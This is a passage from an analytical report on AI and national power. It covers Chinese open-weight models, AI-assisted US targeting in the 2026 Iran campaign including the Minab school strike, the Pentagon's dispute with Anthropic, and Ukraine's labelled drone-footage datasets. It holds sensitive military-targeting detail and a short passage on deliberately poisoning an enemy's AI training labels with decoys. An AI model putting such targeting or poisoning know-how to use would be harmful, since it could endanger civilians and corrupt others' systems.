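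The same history shows why Ding's theory needs caution when applied to security. Germany's lead in chemistry did not make it the largest economy, but it helped in the First World War. When a British blockade cut off the imported nitrates that Germany needed for explosives, German chemists made substitutes using nitrogen from the air. A narrow technical lead can matter a great deal in a war that starts before the slower economic effects arrive.

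Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations, which may be slow to adopt AI, will set the pace of change. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they would rather make societies more resilient than rely on keeping AI out of the wrong hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption trails invention by decades in fields where mistakes endanger lives.

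That is plausible for much of what armies do, but less so for hacking. An intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks doesn't need a regulator's approval or a new factory, and can try a new model on the day it arrives. These theories therefore give more reason to doubt that a lead in AI quickly changes the balance between economies and armies than to doubt that it changes what spies can read.

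### What a lead of a few months is worth

In cyber operations, if a follower is always five months behind, its opponent may have already used or repaired the flaws its new model can find. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar skills become available without safeguards. Slow repairs, like those behind Glasswing's backlog, reduce the benefit of that head start. An attacker may be able to steal a great deal even in a short period when its model can take full control of a browser and its rival's cannot.

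The published gaps also leave out models that the public cannot use. Selected partners were using Mythos Preview from 7 April, two months before Anthropic sold a model of the same class to everyone, so a comparison of public models in May would have missed it. If a Chinese model is five months behind the public frontier, and American agencies use models two months before the public does, those agencies have a lead of about seven months over the Chinese model.

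In its position on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military. Anthropic competes with the open models it is discussing, but the point is sound because China can also keep models secret. The gap between published models is therefore weak evidence of what either country's military has.

If two countries have equally capable models, the one with more chips can run more copies at once. CEPA argues that compute is the deciding factor now that American and Chinese models are nearly equal. A separate dispute is whether a short lead could become permanent if AI takes over AI research.

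### What a country gains by downloading a model

Open-weight models have an obvious appeal for a government that lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June. AISI lists among their benefits that users can run the model privately, no data goes back to its developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw it.

Nearly any finance ministry or intelligence service could afford the hardware to run a single copy of K3. At half a byte to one byte per parameter, the model's weights take up between 1.4 and 2.8 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so K3 needs at least 10 to 20 of them, which cost several hundred thousand dollars. Serving a country's hospitals and schools would take thousands of chips, and almost all the good ones are subject to American export law. A government can therefore escape American control over the model but still depend on the United States for the chips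 to run it.

There is more evidence of companies using open models than of governments using them. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models, but also that they had security weaknesses and censorship. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March, although the two figures are months apart and OpenAI's leaves out ChatGPT.

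The June order strengthened this trend, at least in marketing. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Japanese lab Sakana advertised a new model as free of "the risk of export controls", and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open weights to control their own fate. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

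Critics of this choice think it replaces one dependence with another. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the release of Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's sales of telecoms networks, and argues that the supplier gives away the model, sells the technology around it and profits from customers who can no longer easily leave. Another analyst, quoted by Axios, warned of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries rely on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems.

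The comparison holds for a country that also buys Chinese cloud services, chips and technical support. It is weaker for one that only downloads the weights, since that country can run them on any suitable machine and later switch to another model. But it cannot make the next version itself. If China stopped publishing, the downloaded model would keep working but fall behind newer ones. At the pace AISI estimated in February, frontier hacking skills would increase almost sixfold within a year, so the old model would soon be of little use for defence. Still, the government would have time to find an alternative, which the American order did not allow.

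### Whether China will keep publishing

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, give three reasons why China has supported open weights so far. Free models help offset its shortage of computing power, they give Chinese chipmakers something to design for, and the United States has no legal tools for regulating weights once they are published. All three are motives for a country that is behind, and they would weaken if China took the lead.

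There are signs that China is moving away from open models. In early July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. But nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source". Cheung and Wang thought the government was moving towards a compromise in which companies could freely release basic models, officials would review the most advanced ones, and the most sensitive would stay in China. In October, Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats as a possible shift away from open models.

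Some companies already keep some of their models closed for commercial reasons. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an online service. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that observers have predicted since January 2025 that companies would stop releasing open-weight models generally, and the releases have continued. After that article was written, Moonshot released another open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

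If the releases stopped, other countries would have to fall back on weaker models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best American open-weight model with a score in Epoch AI's data from May, had 140.8 points, about 11 fewer than Kimi K2.6. At a rate of one point a month, that gap equals most of a year of progress. Countries that count on Chinese weights as insurance against Washington therefore depend on a policy that Beijing is reconsidering.

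## AI in US targeting during the 2026 operations against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air and missile campaign against Iran. American forces, using AI to help choose targets, struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The Decoder called the campaign the US military's first large-scale use of generative AI in combat.

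The campaign is the best available test of whether AI models and data make armed forces stronger, because the country with the most of both used them in a real war. The test is limited because the United States was already far stronger than Iran. Iran also has no nuclear weapons, so the war does not show whether AI could find an opponent's nuclear forces.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the main program American commanders use to find targets and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested.

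The Pentagon had far more footage than its analysts could watch. By comparison, one analyst in 2022 would have needed 85 years to review a single day's images from Maxar's commercial satellites, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon's data also sat in separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

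Maven takes the data through five steps.

1. It collects satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and written reports. In 2024 Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a box around each one. Analysts can confirm or correct the label.
3. The program puts everything on one map, so that a radar signal and a drone image of the same missile launcher appear together.
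4. It ranks the targets and suggests aircraft or missiles for each, comparing distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. An officer decides whether to attack, sends the order through the same program and checks the damage on new images.

A language model can work with the text that surrounds images, though it is of little use for spotting a launcher in a photograph. Palantir connected Anthropic's Claude to classified networks in late 2024. Officers can ask it questions in ordinary language and have it search documents or look for patterns across thousands of detections. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask the combined system for a ranked list of one kind of target, such as radar stations or senior officers. After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

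Reports differ on Claude's role. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both can be right if the Post was describing the output of the whole system, which includes Claude.

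### The pace of the strikes

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools could "turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds", according to Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. Cooper was talking about sifting data, which is only part of the work behind a strike. RTÉ reports that he also said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

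A White House count from 8 April totals 13,000 targets, including more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. According to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026), the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

The pace fell by about two-thirds after the first day, to an average of roughly 325 targets a day. Planners had months to prepare the opening strikes. Afterwards, the pace was probably limited by aircraft, crews, munitions and the number of targets still worth hitting, rather than by any slowdown in Maven.

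### How much of this was due to AI

CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven, which is hard to reconcile with earlier American wars. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US-led coalition used about 29,000 bombs and missiles from the air in about a month, roughly two-thirds of them guided. Several bombs may hit one target, so the two totals are not directly comparable, but the United States could clearly mount an air campaign of this size without Maven.

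The evidence that AI saves staff is better. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American history. The comparison may overstate the saving, because the exercises had no real enemy and the 2003 staff may have done other work as well. But even a tenth of that saving would matter more to a small army than to the American one, because a small army could never have assembled 2,000 targeting specialists, though it would still need the satellites, drones and missiles.

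Faster targeting also has a limited effect on the total time a strike takes, because aircraft must still be armed and flown to the target. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the Pentagon, credited computer vision with making targeting ten times faster and language models with making it five times faster again. If finding and approving a target used to take ten hours, and arming an aircraft and flying to the target takes five, a tenfold gain in targeting speed cuts the total from 15 hours to 6. A further fivefold gain from a language model cuts it only to 5.2 hours. To strike much faster than that, the commander would need more aircraft or closer bases.

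Older intelligence also contributed a great deal. American and Israeli agencies had studied Iran for decades, and at least some of the opening targets came from existing files rather than new detections. Maven may have shortened the planning for the first day's strikes, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but planners first needed intelligence on where he would be.

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out that armed forces in China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain also use AI in targeting. The operations against Iran appear to be new in their scale and pace. Other countries would have trouble matching that scale even with the same software.

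The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed. Maven supported almost all of the strikes, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), so it would be difficult to compare strikes made with and without it. Maven's own records could provide better evidence if they show when each target first entered the system, which source it came from, how long approval took and whether the target proved valid. It would be especially useful to know the share of targets that nobody had listed before the war. The Pentagon could also give the same data to two teams, one with Maven and one without, and compare their target lists.

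In early March the Pentagon ordered its units to remove Claude within 180 days, which may have created a natural experiment. Central Command could compare its work before and after the removal, but the comparison would be imperfect because other models may have replaced Claude immediately and fewer targets remained by then.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, named at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same figures and concluded that the United States had fired two cruise missiles at the school. It found reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime.

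The Pentagon has still not published its investigation. AP (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times in March that investigators had attributed the strike to outdated data. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door but was fenced off some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency's file still labelled it a military target, and Central Command's officers took their coordinates from that file. Officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

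In October Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the review said that Maven had recommended the site for attack and that some of Central Command's staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this omission to staff cuts.

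The two reports are compatible, since the outdated file could have been the original mistake and Maven could have passed it on. The evidence that bad data contributed to the attack is fairly strong, because two news organisations learned of it from people familiar with the inquiry. The evidence that automation contributed is weaker, because it depends on unnamed people's judgement of how much their colleagues trusted the software. Nobody has reported that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

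A slower process might have missed the error too. In 1999 the CIA relied on old maps and gave the air force the wrong target in Belgrade, the Chinese embassy. But speed leaves less time for checking. Twenty people working for 24 hours without sleep could spend only about 29 minutes of one person's time reviewing each of 1,000 targets.

Satellite images contained the information needed to correct the file. They showed a sports field painted on the ground, three public entrances, and blue and pink walls. Software that compared old files with new images might have flagged the error. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

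The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare sites in Iran, including the school at Minab. According to another Airwars casualty record (2026), Cooper denied any link to American munitions in the other 38 cases. Because there is no agreed account of who attacked these sites, the damage to them is not evidence about American AI.

Older evidence also comes from Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's detection models in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose afterwards and saw no sign that the models had reduced it. However, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could explain the rise by itself. Nobody outside the government knows which strikes Maven supported, because that information is still classified.

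Shabibi also describes a case with a more direct link, from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, people misidentified the men in a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

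### What the strikes achieved politically

The campaign has had little success in influencing Iran's government to do what the United States wants. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, described the situation in late November, almost nine months after the war began. Khamenei's son now led Iran, Iranian forces were still attacking American bases in the region, and few oil tankers passed through the Strait of Hormuz because of the danger. President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November elections.

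Cooper had reportedly told Washington in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. A faster targeting system helps little at that point. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven can produce many targets, but it does not show whether destroying them will make the other side give in.

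The political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that air attacks force concessions mainly when they defeat the enemy's military strategy, and seldom when they only punish a population or kill its leaders. Iran's strategy was hard to defeat from the air because a few surviving missiles or drones are enough to frighten tankers away from a narrow strait. Iran therefore kept a chokepoint even after losing thousands of military sites.

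Supporters of AI targeting can fairly argue that the war might have gone worse without it. Destroying air defences quickly probably saved American aircrews, and a government with clearer aims might have used the damage to reach a settlement. These are reasons not to blame Maven for the outcome, but they also imply that a lead in AI brings political results only if a government has a workable strategy.

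Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that a system able to cut the time for a strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Karp has a commercial interest in this claim because Palantir sells such a system, Maven, and Iran's continued fighting is evidence against it. Washington may gain more influence over its allies than over its enemies, because NATO allies now use Maven too. An ally that plans its operations with American software would find it hard to fight a war that the United States opposed.

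### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While preparing for the war, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, whose model, Claude, it was about to use. Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

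In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law should determine how the country fights, and that a supplier should have no veto.

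Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and exclude it from military work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Claude was still in Maven when the attack on Iran began the next day.

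The Pentagon had complete control over the copies of Claude it already held. Anthropic could not withdraw them the way it withdrew Fable 5 in June, because they ran on classified systems it could not reach. Anthropic's two prohibitions were only terms in a contract. The court found that the company could not see the military's questions, change the model or shut it down.

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for new versions of Claude, and Anthropic's training influences which requests each one will carry out. A federal appeals court gave weight to this dependence when it upheld one of the government's measures by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at saboteurs and did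 not cover a company that openly enforces its terms.

A month earlier, the California court had ruled for Anthropic in a separate case under another law, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The court accepted, however, that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case it had lost.

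The government excluded Anthropic instead of carrying out its threat to compel the company, and the exclusion caused problems for the government. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily connect other models to its classified systems. In April, while the ban was in force, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model.

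Competition between suppliers was the US government's strongest protection against limits set by any one company. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have all agreed to supply models for classified networks, and each has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Pentagon can now replace any one of them within months, although it would have less choice if they all insisted on the same limits. A government with only one domestic supplier of frontier models would have to accept that company's terms or use a weaker model, and most governments have no domestic supplier.

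## Ukraine: reliance on US intelligence and the value of battlefield data

A state that gets its AI models from abroad may still own data that its suppliers want. Ukraine is an example. Its armed forces relied on the United States for intelligence and satellite images, and in March 2025 Washington withheld both for about a week. By then Ukraine's own drones had been filming a large modern war for three years. In 2026 Britain and Denmark signed agreements to train AI models on that footage.

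### The pause in March 2025

Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued on camera in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025, and the United States halted military aid to Ukraine a few days later. On 5 March the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that the United States had also stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Superville and Klepper report in *Trump administration pauses flow of intelligence to Ukraine* that officials suggested the same day that the suspension might be short.

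Seyler (2025) reported that Ukrainian forces then lost access to Maxar's satellite images on 6 March, and that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency confirmed it had suspended their access. The US government buys images from commercial companies such as Maxar and shares them with partners through the agency's online portal. Some reports said that the State Department had forbidden American companies to supply Ukraine at all. But Maxar, which was in a position to know, told the Kyiv Independent that the restriction covered only images shared through US government programmes.

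Ukrainian forces had used the satellite images to track Russian troops and assess damage from their own strikes, according to Malay Mail (2025). The Kyiv Independent pointed out that they could still learn a good deal from drones, intercepted radio traffic and other allies, and that the United States had only ever shared part of what it knew, sometimes late. But small drones cover little beyond the area near the front, so Ukraine needed satellites to observe airfields, depots and rail yards deep inside Russia. The United States has nearly 250 military satellites, while the other NATO countries together have about 50.

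Accounts differ on whether the pause also weakened Ukraine's defences. *Russia attacks Ukraine's energy supplies as US cuts its access*, an AP report carried by Value the Markets, judged that Ukraine had become much less able both to strike inside Russia and to protect itself from bombardment. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military operations hampered as US cuts critical intelligence sharing*, US officials said they were not withholding information Ukraine needed to defend itself, and that the Starlink satellite internet service was still working. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the harm, but they also said Washington did not want to be seen as helping Ukraine to strike Russia. On their account, then, the pause mainly affected Ukraine's attacks.

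That same week, Russian troops retook most of the land Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. The pause may have helped them, but Russian drones had already been attacking the only good supply road for weeks, so the defeat doesn't show how much the missing intelligence mattered. A longer pause would have shown more, because Ukraine could keep working from its older files for a while. A picture of a missile launcher is useful for a few hours, but one of a factory may be useful for months.

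### What Washington gained

On 11 March, during talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine said it was open to a 30-day ceasefire if Russia agreed, and the United States resumed intelligence sharing and military aid. According to Carleton University, the episode shows that intelligence support can serve as leverage.

The concession was real but fairly small. Zelensky had already proposed a truce in the air and at sea on 4 March, so Ukraine mainly agreed to extend the offer to land. It did not have to stop fighting unless Russia did too, and Russia did not accept. Washington had also halted weapons deliveries, so nobody can tell how much of the pressure came from losing intelligence. Even so, Ukraine changed its position within a week. By contrast, Washington asked foreign governments for nothing when it cut off two AI models in June 2026.

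Intelligence gives a supplier this kind of leverage because the recipient needs new information every day and cannot stockpile it. Last week's satellite pictures do not show where Russian units are now. The supplier keeps everything it has collected. The United States lost little from the pause except some of its allies' trust.

That loss could still reduce its leverage in future. Grey Dynamics' *US Temporary Withdrawal of Intelligence Support to Ukraine* describes the strain the pause caused within NATO. In January 2026 President Macron said that France was now supplying two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. Outsiders cannot check that figure, and it is unclear what he was counting. But a Ukraine with several suppliers would be harder to coerce in this way.

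### Five million labelled frames

Ukraine's own data comes mostly from DELTA, a battle-management system that combines drone video and other reports on a shared map. The title of Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* indicates the scale of collection. Ukraine has collected millions of hours of drone footage since 2022, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*.

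Raw video is of limited use for training a model to recognise targets. People first have to label each tank or gun in a frame so that the model's guesses can be checked against the right answers during training. The Ministry of Defence has built a collection of 5 million annotated frames for a training platform called Avengers Labs. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities.

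Labelling 5 million frames at one minute each would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work, although software can now suggest many of the labels. The labelled frames are fewer than one in 20,000 of those Ukraine has filmed, since a million hours of video at 30 frames a second contains over 100 billion frames. Most of the unlabelled footage adds little, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and many show empty fields.

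The ministry has used the collection to train a system that processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The system detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. This figure doesn't account for false alarms, and a detector can find more targets by flagging more objects, including more that aren't targets. It presumably also excludes targets hidden so well that the people checking the video missed them too.

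Models trained on the frames can steer a drone through the last part of its flight after an operator chooses the target. Others let a drone search an assigned area and find a target by itself. Both make a drone less dependent on its radio link, which Russian jamming often breaks.

### Who may train on the data

Ukraine adopted the rules for sharing the data on 12 March 2026. According to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, by the law firm Asters, companies that join must have no ties to Russia and be under no sanctions, and the ministry reviews their proposals within 30 days. Foreign defence authorities can get access through a treaty or a separate agreement, unless their country is on one of several exclusion lists, such as that of states under EU arms restrictions. Ukrainian companies pay nothing, but other agreements may involve a fee.

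Nobody outside the ministry may copy the frames. A partner brings its model to the platform, trains and tests it there, and uses the results in its own products. Ukraine can therefore admit many partners without giving any of them the collection, but it cannot take back what a model has learned once the partner is using it. A partner that wants its model to recognise next year's Russian equipment will have to return, which gives Ukraine more lasting influence than selling the data once would.

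Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August 2026. Under the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which is not legally binding, each country keeps control of its own data. Ukraine had given allies combat data before, but Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that it had never let a foreign country use the training platform. In September Britain invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects, especially for drones that can operate without communications or satellite navigation. The companies will work with anonymised frames that Ukraine releases after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

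The British armed forces may use the data for "decision support and target identification", according to a defence source quoted in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). One early pilot project combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. Britain planned to install the system first at a defence site to detect protesters and spies.

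What Ukraine received is less clear. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* offers Ukraine help from British universities, researchers and technology companies. It also mentions that Britain had just allowed the missile maker MBDA to release classified information about British parts of the SCALP long-range missile, so that Ukraine could assemble the missile on its own. DroneXL (2026) treats the release as part of what Ukraine got in exchange. That is possible, but Britain had been arming Ukraine for years and might have released the information anyway.

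Denmark followed on 18 November, when its Defence AI Centre signed an access agreement on the same terms. The centre can train models but cannot handle the frames themselves, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains in *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). Danish companies and research institutions may join later.

Ukraine runs a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which it built with software from Palantir, the American company behind the Maven targeting system. More than 100 Ukrainian companies train models on the platform, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Ukraine owns the data but still depends partly on American technology to use it.

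Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister who launched the sharing scheme, called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries. So far it has been useful as something to offer allies. Ukraine could hardly pressure them by threatening to withhold it, because no ally yet depends on Avengers Labs the way Ukraine depended on American satellites.

### What makes a dataset valuable

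*Messier than Oil* (2020), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examined the comparison of data to oil several years before this scheme began. It argued that one can learn little about military AI by adding up how much data each country produces. According to the brief, a country gains an advantage only in a particular application, by being the first to have data for that application stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training.

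Ukraine probably has more useful imagery than the United States for recognising Russian vehicles from small drones, even though American agencies have far more imagery in total. Most of the American images were taken from higher up and at other angles, and nobody has labelled them for this purpose. Ukraine's footage is likewise more useful to Denmark, which worries about Russia, than to a country preparing for a war at sea. Terrain also matters, since a model trained to find tanks in snow and wheat fields may miss them in a jungle.

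A model trained on wrong labels learns wrong answers, and an enemy can cause labelling errors deliberately. If Russian forces put out inflatable tanks and annotators mark them as real, the model will learn to target decoys, which wastes drones. In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) list poisoned data among the ways to attack an opponent's AI. They also note that higher-quality data can make up for a smaller quantity, so a small, specialised model often does as well in its own field as a large frontier model.

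Battlefield data also goes out of date as the enemy adapts. When Russian crews weld cages over their tanks, or engineers change the shape of the Shahed, a model trained on older images will miss more of these targets until someone collects and labels new images. Ukraine's forces see such changes first, and the frames reach British companies only after a delay, so Ukraine's own developers will usually stay somewhat ahead of those companies.

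Exclusive data is even more valuable. The Ukrainian ministry calls its collection unique, and no NATO army has anything comparable because none has fought a war like this one. But Russia films the same battlefield, and its footage shows Western tanks and guns in combat. That footage would greatly interest China, and Russia could offer access to it much as Ukraine offers access to its own.

Finally, the owner needs enough computing power to train a model, but far less than a frontier developer needs. A typical detection program uses roughly 200 billion operations to process one frame, and training on a frame takes about three times as many. A hundred passes through 5 million frames would take 3 × 10²⁰ operations, which a single Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its rated speed could complete in about nine days.

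Sharper images and repeated experiments would multiply the computing needed, but a modest cluster would still be enough. More chips matter mainly for speed. Katie Caroll, a US Space Force fellow at CSET, has argued that faster access to commercial chips could let an army retrain an important model in days instead of weeks. If an enemy changes its equipment every month, a delay of several weeks would leave the model out of date much of the time.

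### Does the state with the most data win?

Many people have expected China to lead in AI because of its data. *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (Ryseff, 2020) described a common view that data had come to matter more than elite researchers and fast computers. Chinese experts believed that a larger population and weaker privacy rules gave China a lasting advantage.

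In its brief, CSET doubted the military part of this claim. Commercial data rarely fits military tasks, and models trained on it do not transfer well to them. For example, hundreds of millions of shopping records will not help a drone recognise a camouflaged gun. Newer training methods might also reduce the need for large real-world datasets, although CSET thought it unclear how well these methods would suit military uses. That is still unresolved, and Britain and Ukraine have included synthetic data (artificially generated training examples) in their joint research.

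Some effective drone technology in the war has needed little or no training data. In 2024 Ukraine fitted drones with software that locks onto a target in the camera's picture and follows it. Grossman and Goldman describe how the operator hands over control to the software before the drone comes within range of Russian jammers. The technique is decades old and does not need an archive of millions of frames, because the software only has to find the same patch of pixels again. In 2025 Russia regained the advantage by guiding drones through long fibre-optic cables, a method that nobody can jam and that requires no training data.

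Collecting everything is sometimes useful, because large, varied collections help much more with finding people in a hidden network than with recognising a tank. In Iraq in 2007, the US National Security Agency began to combine intercepted communications with satellite images, reports from raids and other information about the networks that planted roadside bombs. Processing the data inside the country meant that soldiers received the results in hours or even minutes, rather than days or weeks. Analysts could identify a bomb maker by connecting a phone number, which meant little on its own, with a raid and an address.

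Much of an intelligence service's work is of this kind, so China's data could give it an advantage. Travel records, payments and camera footage from a whole population would help China find a foreign agent, or a citizen who meets one. CSET's doubts are about weapons and battlefield operations, so they apply less to intelligence work.

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found strong evidence that China's surveillance data has helped its AI companies. They identified more than 7,000 Chinese facial-recognition firms and searched nearly three million government contracts for those the firms had won. They then used China's official software register to see what software each firm produced before and after a contract, and whether it was for government or commercial customers.

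A company that supplies facial recognition to the police often gets to train its software on police video. But a government contract also brings money, prestige and useful contacts, which could also help the company grow. To isolate the effect of the video, the economists compared contracts with police forces that had many surveillance cameras and contracts with forces that had few. Both kinds bring in a government customer, but only the first brings much video.

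Suppose firms serving camera-rich police forces go from four new commercial programs to nine, while firms serving camera-poor ones go from four to seven. The first group gains five programs and the second gains three, so the extra data would account for two. In the real records, firms with data-rich contracts later produced substantially more commercial software than firms with data-poor ones. The comparison would mislead if camera-rich police forces had picked more promising firms, so it matters that the economists also looked at how the firms were doing before they won their contracts.

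*AI-tocracy* (2023), which the same economists wrote with Andrew Kao, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after episodes of unrest, and that these purchases made later protests less likely. The companies that won the contracts also became more innovative. A government that buys technology to control its population can therefore also strengthen the industry that makes it, which gives the government further reason to keep buying it.

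These results are compatible with CSET's scepticism. Police video helped the companies because their commercial products also recognised faces. The data went from the state to private firms, whereas the usual fear about China is that commercial data will flow to the army. The economists counted software products, a measure that is weak evidence of quality and no evidence about weapons. Their findings support an advantage for China in surveillance technology, both at home and for export, but an army that wants to find tanks from the air would learn more from Ukraine's 5 million frames.

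## AI and the search for hidden nuclear forces

The kind of software Ukraine trains to spot tanks could also look for nuclear missile launchers, but it would have to be far more reliable. Finding 70 per cent of the enemy's guns is a good result for an army, but a government that finds 70 per cent of a rival's nuclear missiles still can't attack safely, because the rest could destroy its cities.

If AI could prevent nuclear retaliation, the leading state could make demands that its rivals would find very hard to refuse. Nobody has tried to disarm a nuclear power in this way, so the debate rests on physics, Cold War history and guesses about how leaders would behave.

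### Why surviving weapons deter an attack

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can skip the first step, as the political scientist James Fearon explains in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion, and it has kept them despite the far larger American arsenal.

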